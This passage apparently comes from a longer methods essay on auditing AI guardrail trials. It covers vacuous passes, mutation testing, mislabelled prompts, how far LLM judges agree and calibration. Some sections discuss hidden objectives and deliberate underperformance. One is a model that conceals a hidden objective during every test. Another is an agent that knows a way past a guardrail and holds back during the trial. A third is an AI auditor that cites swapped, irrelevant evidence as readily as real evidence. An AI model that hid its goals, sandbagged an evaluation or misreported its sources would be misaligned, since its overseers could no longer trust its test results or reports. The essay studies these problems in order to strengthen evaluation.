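The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks a release just as a violation does. It also made the gate compare the number of cases that ran with the number expected, which the gate calculates from the case definitions so that adding a case raises it automatically. The next build failed on the same six of eight that had been passing for two weeks, and the gate passed again only after every case could run. The repair also added eleven tests for the new decision rule. Six of them failed on the old code, each because the old rule had passed an empty set. An input in which nothing runs is easy to construct, and Jeon recommends including one whenever somebody builds or changes a gate.

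The repaired gate confirmed that the cases ran, but not that each detector found what it should. It printed the detectors' results without using them in its verdict. Separate work on the same detectors found that one was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. A tiny change in the data could have stopped it from firing, and the repaired gate would still have passed. In the development system that Jeon measured, software had generated all 124,432 sensor readings in the main table, including some recorded under the names of measuring instruments.

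The expected count can also be wrong, because it depends on a list of case definitions. If somebody deletes a definition, the expected and actual counts fall together and still match. Salas (2026) argues in *Change-Provenant Supervision* that no record can prove its own completeness. The paper considers records that link each of a language model's training examples to the policies under which somebody approved it, so that a company can find outdated examples when a policy changes. If one link is missing, the record is identical to the complete record that would exist if there had never been such a link. A procedure that reads only the record must give the same answer about its completeness in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

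Salas tried this on six synthetic policy changes, removing one important link from the records for each. All six packages still passed the checks on their hashes and receipts, although together they contained six of the 40 examples that should have been removed. A separate procedure that tested every remaining example against the current policy rejected all six packages. The equivalent for the refund trial is a list of the planned emails, which the company gives to somebody else before the first run.

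### Missing results in AI systems

The telemetry gate had nothing to do with AI guardrails, but its decision rule would treat verdicts the same way whatever produced them. Many steps in a guardrail trial can end without a result. The agent may crash before it proposes a refund, the guardrail's server may time out, or the LLM judge may return a blank. A script that counts only harmful outcomes treats all of these cases as safe.

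Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automatic checks on the output of a deployed AI agent that builds interactive content from users' requests. Some of the checks have to load the finished product in a browser. When the system judged a product unsafe to load, it skipped these checks and recorded each one as a pass. Across four samples, it skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken products and on one of 972 acceptable ones. A skipped check was therefore strong evidence that the product was broken. Even perfect versions of these checks could have caught at most about 84% of the broken products, because they never ran on the rest.

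Many of the checks were also uninformative when they did run. Three never flagged anything in Xu's main samples, and three others flagged at least 96% of both broken and acceptable products. A detector for blank output caught none of 90 products that people had labelled blank. The most informative check flagged 63 of 235 broken products and 15 of 315 acceptable ones. If one product in five is broken, passing this check lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 16%, by the formula above. These figures come from one deployment, the four samples may overlap, and "broken" partly reflects the verdict of the system's own AI judge. They still show that a reader can learn little from a list of 13 checks about what the checks can catch.

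AI agents can also pass some benchmark tasks without doing anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent passes tasks where the database should stay unchanged, such as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Anyone publishing a guardrail trial could run such an agent as a baseline to show readers how much of the score requires no action.

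Inactivity can affect safety comparisons too. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, a run counts as passing the safety criteria even if its task has none. The benchmark also compares harnesses, the software through which a model acts. Runs in Claude Code failed a safety criterion 3.0 percentage points more often than runs in Codex. Among runs that left files behind, the gap was 0.5 points, and its 95% interval included zero. A likely explanation is that a run that leaves no files has little in it that could break a safety rule, so some of the apparent difference in safety may be a difference in how often the agent produced anything.

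Counting an empty result as safe is sometimes defensible. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, reports counting three empty responses out of 37,660 as refusals because they give no harmful help. So few responses make no practical difference, but the same rule would badly mislead readers about a system that often returned nothing. A kit should therefore give the number of empty results as well as the rule for scoring them.

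Some AI researchers already keep these states apart. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) records a disabled check as disabled and leaves it out of every measure that needs it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives each check on an agent's work three possible verdicts, including "incapacity" for a check that could not assess the work. It borrows the idea of a vacuous pass from formal verification, where engineers prove that a hardware or software design satisfies a specification. Verification tools now routinely look for properties that hold only trivially, but *Bounded Loops* reports no known equivalent for the hand-written checks on AI agents. An equivalent might well be worth building, since Hill cites an IBM report that about 20% of formulas in first verification runs held trivially and that this always pointed to a real problem.

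### Deleting refusals to see who notices

Completing every case shows that a check ran, but not that it could have failed. Software engineers investigate this with mutation testing, in which they put small faults into a program, one at a time, and see whether its tests fail.

Hill applied the method to the evidence-kit verifier in which an outside engineer had found a serious flaw, starting from the version with the engineer's fix. This version had 112 places where it could record a reason for refusing a kit. Hill's tool deleted one of these refusals, ran the project's test suite, and checked whether the verifier still passed a valid kit and still refused 16 kits with known faults. If none of these checks detected the deletion, the tool counted the refusal as untested. It then restored that refusal and deleted the next.

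The tests missed 75 of the 112 deletions. Meanwhile, Hill had found four more defects by hand and fixed them in the usual way, adding a faulty kit for each to show that the verifier now refused it. These fixes added seven refusals. Hill later wrote tests for each refusal that the first measurement had shown to be untested.

| State of the verifier | Deletions noticed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 37 of 112 | 33.0% |
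| After the four fixes | 39 of 119 | 32.8% |
| After tests for individual refusals | 112 of 119 | 94.1% |

The four fixes corrected real flaws, but the tests still detected the deletion of exactly 37 of the original 112 refusals. Five of the seven new refusals were also untested. Fixing what an auditor found therefore gives readers little reason to trust the rest of the verifier.

The jump to 94.1% is less impressive than it looks. As Hill points out, a test written to fail when a particular refusal disappears will raise a score that counts such failures. The second effort was also much bigger, with 75 new tests against four fixes. Hill couldn't have known beforehand whether a kit existed that would trigger each refusal, but one did for almost all of them.

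Collections of faulty kits are a weak substitute for this work. Hill's 16 kits, used without the other tests, detected only ten of the 112 deletions, and they could not have detected more than 16 because each kit can expose at most one. If only one refusal stops a faulty kit, the kit gets through only when that refusal is deleted. If two or more refusals stop it, no single deletion lets it through.

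The measuring tool had the same weakness as the thing it measured. Its first run after the fixes scored 119 out of 119 because the test suite was already failing before the tool deleted anything, so every deletion appeared to be detected. The tool now stops unless the unmodified verifier passes first. A verifier can also reject a kit for the wrong reason. On a copy of the project in which a default Windows setting had changed the line endings, the verifier rejected all 20 faulty kits then in the collection, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the reason the kit was there to test. It also rejected the valid kit, so a tester could tell that something was wrong.

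Even a genuine perfect score doesn't show that the verifier catches every fault. A later version scored 143 out of 143, after Hill had excluded three refusals that no kit could trigger. The outside engineer then reported a kit that this version accepted and should have refused. Mutation testing of this kind deletes existing refusals to find the untested ones, so it couldn't reveal that nobody had written a refusal for this fault.

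Jeon and Hill each worked alone. Hill wrote both the verifier and the tool that measured it, although an outside engineer audited the verifier. Jeon does not name the telemetry system, so readers can check the figures only against a snapshot that Jeon prepared. Jeon was also looking for faults of this type and kept no count of the systems that were sound. Their studies show that a check can pass without examining anything and how to detect this, but not how often it happens in published kits.

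### Labels and citations that point to the wrong thing

A check can run in full, be capable of failing, and still compare the wrong things. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found this in his own project. The plan was to give 30 chest X-ray studies to models from five families, using two prompts, A and B, for 300 calls in total. Sixty of these calls went to Claude, 30 labeled A and 30 labeled B. But the program had loaded a third prompt, C, before it tried to switch to A or B, and the switch never reached the code that sent the requests, so all 60 calls used C.

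The file names, progress messages and table columns all had the intended labels, so the experiment would have looked balanced to anyone comparing them. Kozłowski discovered the error by tracing the code, because nobody had kept the requests. Reading a single outgoing request would have revealed the error before the project produced 60 useless outputs.

The log had also marked two empty output files "ok", and another file was missing, which left 297 usable reports. Four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed. The original analysis had removed missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then matched the remaining results by their position in the list, so after the first gap it could be comparing one patient's result with another's.

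Kozłowski was able to repair the matching, which changed the number of comparisons between conditions that fell below the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple testing from 18 to 20, out of 45. The new numbers follow correctly from the saved data, but he withdrew the claims about prompts and the ranking of models because they depended on comparisons that had never taken place, and recalculation could not supply them. The public archive still contained old model names and results after he had corrected the manuscript, so a reader could have checked its files carefully and learned only about an obsolete version of the study.

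A refund kit could go wrong in the same way if its "guardrail on" label came from the test plan rather than the running system. The logs should record the settings the guardrail loaded, and a check should fail if the two arms have the same settings. Attestation can help by identifying the code that ran, if it also covers the settings.

In a written report, somebody also has to choose which records to cite. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether an AI auditor notices when its evidence belongs to another case. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. In some conditions it also received "internal evidence", a summary of what happened inside a second model as that model processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped this evidence between cases. Yoo instructed the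 auditor to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding.

The model cited the swapped evidence almost as often as the real evidence, averaging 9.65 citations per report against 10.13. Human reviewers gave all 60 reports the worst possible score for misuse of evidence. An automatic citation check can still give all of these reports full marks, because it tests only whether each cited item exists in the package.

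Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct about the policy, since the auditor could still read the passage, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The figure of 39 is somewhat uncertain because all of those reports scored exactly four out of five for correctness, and when two reviewers scored the same reports, their correctness scores matched only about half the time. The finding about misuse is much better supported. Yoo used only one small auditor and did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake.

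The swap is a useful test, similar to deleting a refusal. A company that uses a language model to write up its guardrail trial could give the model the logs of a different trial. If the write-up is just as confident, the model's citations are no evidence that the logs support what it writes.

### Claims that a well-tested check supports

A consistency check can still support several useful claims about a trial. Each needs something more than the word "PASS":

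| Claim about the refund trial | What the check needs |
|---|---|
| Every planned email has an outcome in both arms | A list of emails that somebody outside the company has held since before the trial, and a rule that missing outcomes block a pass |
| The totals follow from the logged verdicts | A script that recomputes them, and a demonstration that it fails when somebody alters a verdict |
| The records contain none of the faults on a stated list | An example of each fault that the check refuses for the right reason, and a sound kit that it accepts |
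| The arms differed only in the guardrail | Settings recorded from the running system, and a comparison of those settings between the arms |

With these in place, a reader can rely on "12 of 300" as an accurate count of what the company logged. Kozłowski's benchmark could not have supported even the equivalent modest claim about the two prompts. The list of faults should be public so that readers can see what it leaves out.

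None of this tests the verdicts themselves. Every check in the table can pass when an LLM judge has marked harmful responses as safe.

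## Whether agreement between judges shows that the scores are right

An LLM judge receives the user's request, the chatbot's response and a written definition of harm, then gives the response a label such as "safe" or "harmful". A guardrail trial relies on these labels being correct.

Running several judges and reporting how well they agree is cheaper than paying people to read the responses and check the labels. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle vague questions about images, cites the agreement of four LLM judges on 250 responses as evidence that its evaluation is credible. Their agreement coefficient was 0.867, above the conventional threshold of 0.80, but the four judges came from only two companies. The study also had four people rate one judge's verdicts. This is better evidence, although people who have seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it.

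### Agreement that chance would produce

Suppose two judges each call 95% of responses safe, and their verdicts are independent of each other. They both answer "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of responses and both answer "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

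Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In the example, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is zero. A guardrail trial counts flags, and although each judge flags 50 of the 1,000 responses, they flag only two or three of the same ones.

Real safety judges can come close to this. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same chatbot responses in six languages and asked about six criteria, including whether the response was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that works for any number of judges (and is not Cronbach's alpha). For violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics, the judges agreed on safety about 90% to 92%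 of the time, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% to 79% of the time, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01, slightly worse than chance. (The figures for French and Farsi in this second group are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, but the range is the same without them.)

Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges were far more lenient. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study can't show which judges were right.

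A low coefficient can also mislead. When nearly every response gets the same label, a few disagreements are enough to make alpha low. The judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether the English advice responses were refusals, but alpha was only 0.40. A kit should therefore give the counts behind the coefficient, including how many responses both judges flagged and how many only one did.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels and found that every judge's raw agreement was higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, where people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, the gap was 34 to 41 percentage points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The judge with the highest kappa had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which would imply chance agreement of 69%, too high for labels as balanced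 as the paper describes. Part of the gap may come from pairs that people called ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa may include. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes. Suppose two judges flag every response that contains the word "explosive" and pass all others. Their kappa is 1, but they flag refusals to discuss explosives and pass bomb-making instructions that don't contain the word.

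Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) err together on pairs of responses with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. The formula for requests written from shared templates also applies here and gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. A company that counts ten votes on each response as ten observations will therefore overstate its certainty. In one of their comparisons between two sets of responses, this mistake alone produced a significant difference in 28% of resampled panels.

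More accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on general preference pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy averaged 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

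Part of that correlation could come from wrong reference labels, since three judges that correctly reject a wrong label will appear to err together. In a check on the ten weaker judges, Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate, but label errors would matter more for judges that are rarely wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem with a different panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The audit of the HarmBench leaderboard counted a response as a pass only if two judges gave it full marks, but that rule doesn't catch mistakes that both judges make.

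### Verdicts that should change and verdicts that should stay the same

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing a judge without comparing it to other judges. They edit the text and check whether the verdict changes. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and changes it when an edit alters the construct enough to change the correct verdict. Most research on judge bias tests only the first condition, for example by lengthening or reformatting an answer.

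Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on text x, and Tx for the text after an edit T. The two measures are

S = probability that J(x) = J(Tx), over edits that preserve the construct

R = probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx), over edits that change it

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. Both should be close to 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that S and R place no limit on each other. For any two numbers s and r between 0 and 1, a judge can repeat its original verdict with probability s whenever an edit preserves the construct, and switch its verdict with probability r whenever an edit changes the construct. No edit does both, so the two probabilities can be set separately, and this judge has S = s and R = r.

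A judge that calls everything safe never changes its verdict, so it has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0. A judge that switches its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R gives both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers separately.

The proof shows that nobody can infer R from S, but the two may still be related in practice. The judge constructed in the proof needs information about which kind of edit it is evaluating, while a real judge has only the text. For a real judge, a cutoff that makes it less likely to change its verdict will tend to raise S and lower R.

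In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini came close to being the constant judge. It gave every advice response the same safety label, so its verdicts matched across all six languages 100% of the time and alpha was undefined. A reader who saw only the 100% would think it was the best judge in the study. GPT-4o-mini had also written all the responses it judged.

#### The experiment with scientific claims

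Chen and colleagues tested whether judges can tell when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some of their edits widened the scope of a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all" or extending a finding to a new population. Others strengthened the claim, such as by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The control edits changed only the form, such as formatting, formality or clause order.

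One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then read each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. If a language model had instead decided which verdicts should change, the experiment would have measured only whether models agree with each other. The three readers agreed on 85% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues dropped any type of edit with agreement below 75% and kept only the pairs where the majority saw the intended effect. That left 246 of 288 construct-changing pairs and 96 of 190 controls.

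Seven judges, all from other model families, graded the sentences. To compare them fairly, Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts using cutoffs that kept each judge's S at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered (S = 0.945) and 31.9% of those that should have (R = 0.319). They were responding to the construct, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes to it.

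Two judges had the same S, 0.906, but one had an R of 0.447 and the other 0.245. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, but gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. It was the least repeatable judge, so someone choosing a judge for repeatability would have rejected the most sensitive one.

The judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength (0.383 against 0.262), and all seven showed this pattern. They were worst at noticing a deleted hedge, which changed the verdict 21% of the time.

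These figures have several weaknesses. The judges were mostly small, cheap models. Some gave mostly the same few grades, which left few usable cutoffs. GLM-4.7-flash had only two, and the one chosen put its S at 0.979, which probably lowered its R. Both control edits that made sentences longer failed the agreement test, so S doesn't cover sensitivity to length. The study is described as covering four domains, but the main text doesn't name them, and its editing instructions all concern scientific sentences. The abstract and conclusion also report a result about prompting models to be accurate that the body lists as "not measured here". This inconsistency doesn't affect S or R.

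#### What carries over to safety scoring

The definitions, the proof and the constant judge apply to any verdict, including "harmful". The 0.319 doesn't carry over to safety scoring, because a judge that misses a change as subtle as a deleted "may" might still easily tell a refusal from a page of weapon instructions. But safety scoring has subtle cases too. Adding one quantity can make a vague answer about a dangerous procedure usable, and a judge that relies mainly on topic and tone would give both versions the same label.

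The chatbot company could measure this directly by making two edited versions of each of a few hundred responses. One version would reword or translate the response without making it more or less useful to an attacker. The other would add or remove the detail that makes it usable. Before any judge saw the pairs, relevant experts would decide which verdicts should change. A low R would suggest that the judge misses borderline harm, but it wouldn't give the judge's overall miss rate, because ordinary responses aren't all borderline.

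### Four judges and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compares AI judges with clinicians on a question closer to safety. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and gave the remainder to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A safe response would recognise that information was missing, or at least avoid a confident answer. The same four models then judged all 200 responses, including their own. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled 50 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts or which model had written each response.

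The judges agreed with one another fairly well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.65. But on the 50 shared responses, they approved between 66% and 84%, while the stricter clinician approved 52%. Measured against that clinician, the judges mostly erred by being too lenient. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 17 responses and too strict on one. Adding more judges wouldn't average out an error that they all make in the same direction. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four judges approved.

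The other clinician approved 70%, and by that standard only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 responses, so whether the judges are too permissive depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. The conversations were also cut crudely, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 responses were still answerable. That doesn't seem to explain the leniency, however, because the gap between the judges and the majority of the three human raters was wider on the 28 responses to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, at 29 percentage points instead of 21.

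The choice of judge also changed how safe a model looked compared with the others. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own responses overconfident, the second-best result of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 to third. Part of the difference is that GPT-5.5 rated all four models leniently. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found that judges tended to favour models from their own provider, though the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was too imprecise to be conclusive.

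### A judge that counted warnings as errors

A judge that makes the same errors in both arms of a trial may still give a fair comparison. Errors are a more serious problem when the treatment changes how often the judge makes them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports this problem in Rodrigues's own research.

In his experiment, three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent saw everything the others wrote. An LLM judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that contradicted one. Sharing messages raised the error rate from 0.289 to 0.554, and it looked as if the booking agent's mistake had spread to the other agents.

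But the judge also flagged sentences like "the booking agent has us in Lisbon, but the trip is to Barcelona". An agent that writes this has caught the mistake. Rodrigues had three new judges, from three companies, label each fact in 1,832 outputs and distinguish errors that an agent asserted from errors that it attributed to somebody else. The change in mentions of wrong facts is the sum of the two:

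change in mentions = change in assertions + change in reports

+0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

The increase came entirely from reports. Assertions showed no clear change (95% interval −0.0458 to +0.0041). Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that sharing messages had spread the error. He had saved only the first judge's summaries from the runs behind the published version of that claim, so he could not rescore those runs and used outputs from a later version of the experiment.

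The new judges agreed well with the original judge when scored on mentions, with a kappa of 0.708. A developer who tested the original judge by comparing it with other judges on the same question would have found nothing wrong.

The same thing could easily happen in a guardrail trial. Suppose a guardrail replaces dangerous answers with warnings such as "I can't explain how to mix these two chemicals, because the gas could kill you." A judge that flags any mention of the danger would count these warnings as harmful. Because the warnings appear only in the guarded arm, the guardrail would look much less effective than it is.

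No human has checked the new labels yet, and the main comparison included only ten trials with shared messages. In later runs, with 40 new trials per condition, assertions fell by 0.0505 if two judges had to agree and rose by 0.0161 if either was enough. The original increase of 0.265 is very unlikely to have been mostly assertions, but a small effect in either direction remains possible.

### What makes a validator independent

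Using another company's model as a judge may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between three models from Google. Pairs of one frontier and one weaker open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because weaker judges make more mistakes. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

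Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote per item to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Published descriptions of AI agents rarely give readers enough information to judge whether a validator is independent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public sources about agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. A source clearly met their standard if it gave evidence that the validator was separate from the component that acted, or that it relied on meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically count. Four sources clearly met the standard, 36 partly met it, 20 were unclear, two showed that no such validator existed, and the question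 didn't apply to one.

One person did the coding, and the sample was not meant to be representative. The sample also covers only what the sources disclose, so it can't show how many agents lack independent checks. But a reader of an evidence kit also has only the disclosed material. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stating who or what validates, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent used, and what happens when the check fails.

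The second and third of these matter most for scoring. In the refund trial, a judge from another company that reads only the agent's summary still depends on the agent's account of what it did, while a script that reads the bank's records doesn't. The company should therefore base its scores on the bank's records wherever they show the outcome.

### Calibrating a judge against people

The first argument for LLM judges is that they are cheap. Rodrigues's rescoring took 5,757 calls and cost $2.71, barely enough to pay a person for ten minutes of reading. Without cheap judges, many trials would be far smaller or would not happen. People are also imperfect graders, as the two clinicians showed. Strong judges do well when the right answer is definite. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

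Repeatability is also an advantage, because anybody with the same model and prompt can rerun the scoring, but it is little evidence that a judge is unbiased. Norman and colleagues found two judges with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 that clearly favoured answers because of their position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions.

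The best defence is that a developer can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a procedure in which people and the judge label the same calibration sample of responses. The developer uses this sample to estimate the judge's detection and false alarm rates, which the correction in the chatbot example took as known. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from both the trial and the calibration sample.

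That second source of uncertainty can be large. Suppose people find 50 harmful responses in the sample and the judge flagged 45 of them. Its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. If one response in 20 is harmful, people would have to read about 1,000 responses to find those 50. They can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the flagged responses than of the others, as long as the calculation accounts for the unequal sampling.

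The human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the labels are treated as the truth, the resulting score measures only the judge's agreement with the annotators. The developer can correct for this if they know the annotators' error rates and if, given the truth, the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. The second condition fails if, for example, the judge and the annotators both tend to overlook harmful instructions written as fiction.

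Calibrating a judge on an existing public dataset is risky. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that used only surface features, such as length and patterns of characters. On four public datasets of paired answers, these programs picked the labelled winner 55% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of a judge's agreement with those labels could therefore come just from a preference for a certain length or style.

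A calibration good enough to support the scoring link would include the following:

| What the developer reports | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Blind human labels for a random sample from each arm, including responses the judge passed | Errors that depend on the treatment, as in Rodrigues's experiment |
| Detection and false alarm rates for each kind of harm and each language | A judge that works for violence but not for financial advice |
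| Labels from at least two people, with their disagreements | A correction that depends on which expert did the labelling |
| Pairs of responses that differ by one edit, with people deciding whether the verdict should change | A judge that is consistent but insensitive |
| The judge's version and prompt, its raw replies, and the rule for unreadable ones | A change in the score that comes from the judge or the script |

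The last row matters when a developer upgrades its judge. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next size up raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%, with the responses unchanged. A company that made a similar upgrade between two guardrail trials might count more harmful responses in the second trial only because the new judge catches more of them. If the company had kept the first trial's responses, it could find out by rescoring them with the new judge.

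## Whether a trial result holds in deployment

Suppose the refund company ran every planned email in both arms, bank records confirm the outcomes, and the guardrail did cut unauthorised refunds from 60 to 12 on the 300 test emails. A customer who buys the guardrail will receive different emails from different attackers, and may connect it to a different agent. The extrapolation link is the inference from the trial to those conditions. Running more emails of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not strengthen this inference.

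### What a clean record can't rule out

Some sceptics think that no behavioural test can support the most important safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addresses, for example, the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that concealed a hidden objective during every test would produce the same record as a model with no hidden objective, so a tester couldn't tell from the record which model they had.

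The formula for a passed check leads to the same conclusion. If the tests have no chance of exposing a hidden objective, an initial 10% probability that one exists should still be 10% after a thousand clean results. If the tests would expose it half the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. The argument therefore applies fully only to a model that conceals perfectly. But clean results don't show how well a model can conceal an objective, and repeating a test adds little if the same concealment would work each time.

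Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile, though possibly true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the result to the claim. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for claims about bias, about robustness within stated bounds, and about the presence of a capability, which a model can demonstrate by using it. For claims that a model has no deception or hidden objectives, they also want evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

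Probes also have an extrapolation problem, because success on test scenarios does not by itself show that a probe would recognise deception no researcher had set up. Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence could be just as fragile, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They recommend a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement.

Part of their argument doesn't apply to a guardrail trial. The refund company claims that its guardrail blocks unauthorised refunds whatever the agent's reasons for proposing them, not that the agent has no hidden objectives. But the same difficulty arises if the agent knows how to get a refund past the guardrail and doesn't try during the trial, because the company would then have tested the guardrail against weaker attempts than the agent can make.

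### Declaring the assumptions

An older proposal, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), keeps behavioural tests but limits what developers may conclude from them. It discusses tests for dangerous capabilities, in which evaluators give a model proxies for a harmful task. If the model fails the proxies, the evaluators infer that it couldn't do the harmful task either.

That inference rests on three assumptions. The evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Completing the harmful task must require the ability to complete the proxy task, since otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm another way. The evaluators must also have brought out the model's full ability, which they may not have done if better tools would have helped it or if it deliberately underperformed. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions,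 including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. In their view, if the justification is inadequate, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and development should stop. This position allows narrow claims, but it is not much easier on developers than the sceptical view. They think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, especially for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes to harm that no human had considered.

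The refund company could state that its 300 emails include every important kind of attack, that attackers who fail in the trial would also fail in deployment, and that its testers tried as hard as a thief would. A customer could then dispute a specific claim, for example by pointing out that none of the emails are in Spanish. But the statement wouldn't help either of them find an attack that neither had thought of.

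### Fixed prompts and the mix of real requests

Existing safety tests do little to help developers justify the first of these assumptions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single-turn exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and scores one reply. They also found that 89% use fixed test data and 81% cover only risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only two benchmarks were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

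Fixed data is a particular problem for guardrails, because a developer can train a guardrail on the same published prompts that customers later use to test it. The miss rate in use then depends on the mix of attacks, as in the comparison of two refund guardrails. Suppose the guardrail misses 4% of familiar attacks and 20% of new ones. A benchmark of familiar prompts gives a miss rate of 4%, but if nine in ten real attacks are new, the rate in use is 18.4%.

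Rewording the old prompts would show whether the guardrail had memorised them, but not how well it catches a new kind of attack. To test that, the developer could leave one family of attacks out of training and tuning, then measure the miss rate on that family. Repeating this for each family would give a range of miss rates for attacks excluded from training and tuning.

The mix of requests also matters when none of them is new. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of test requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku:

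| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Requests per 100,000 real queries | Expected unrefused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
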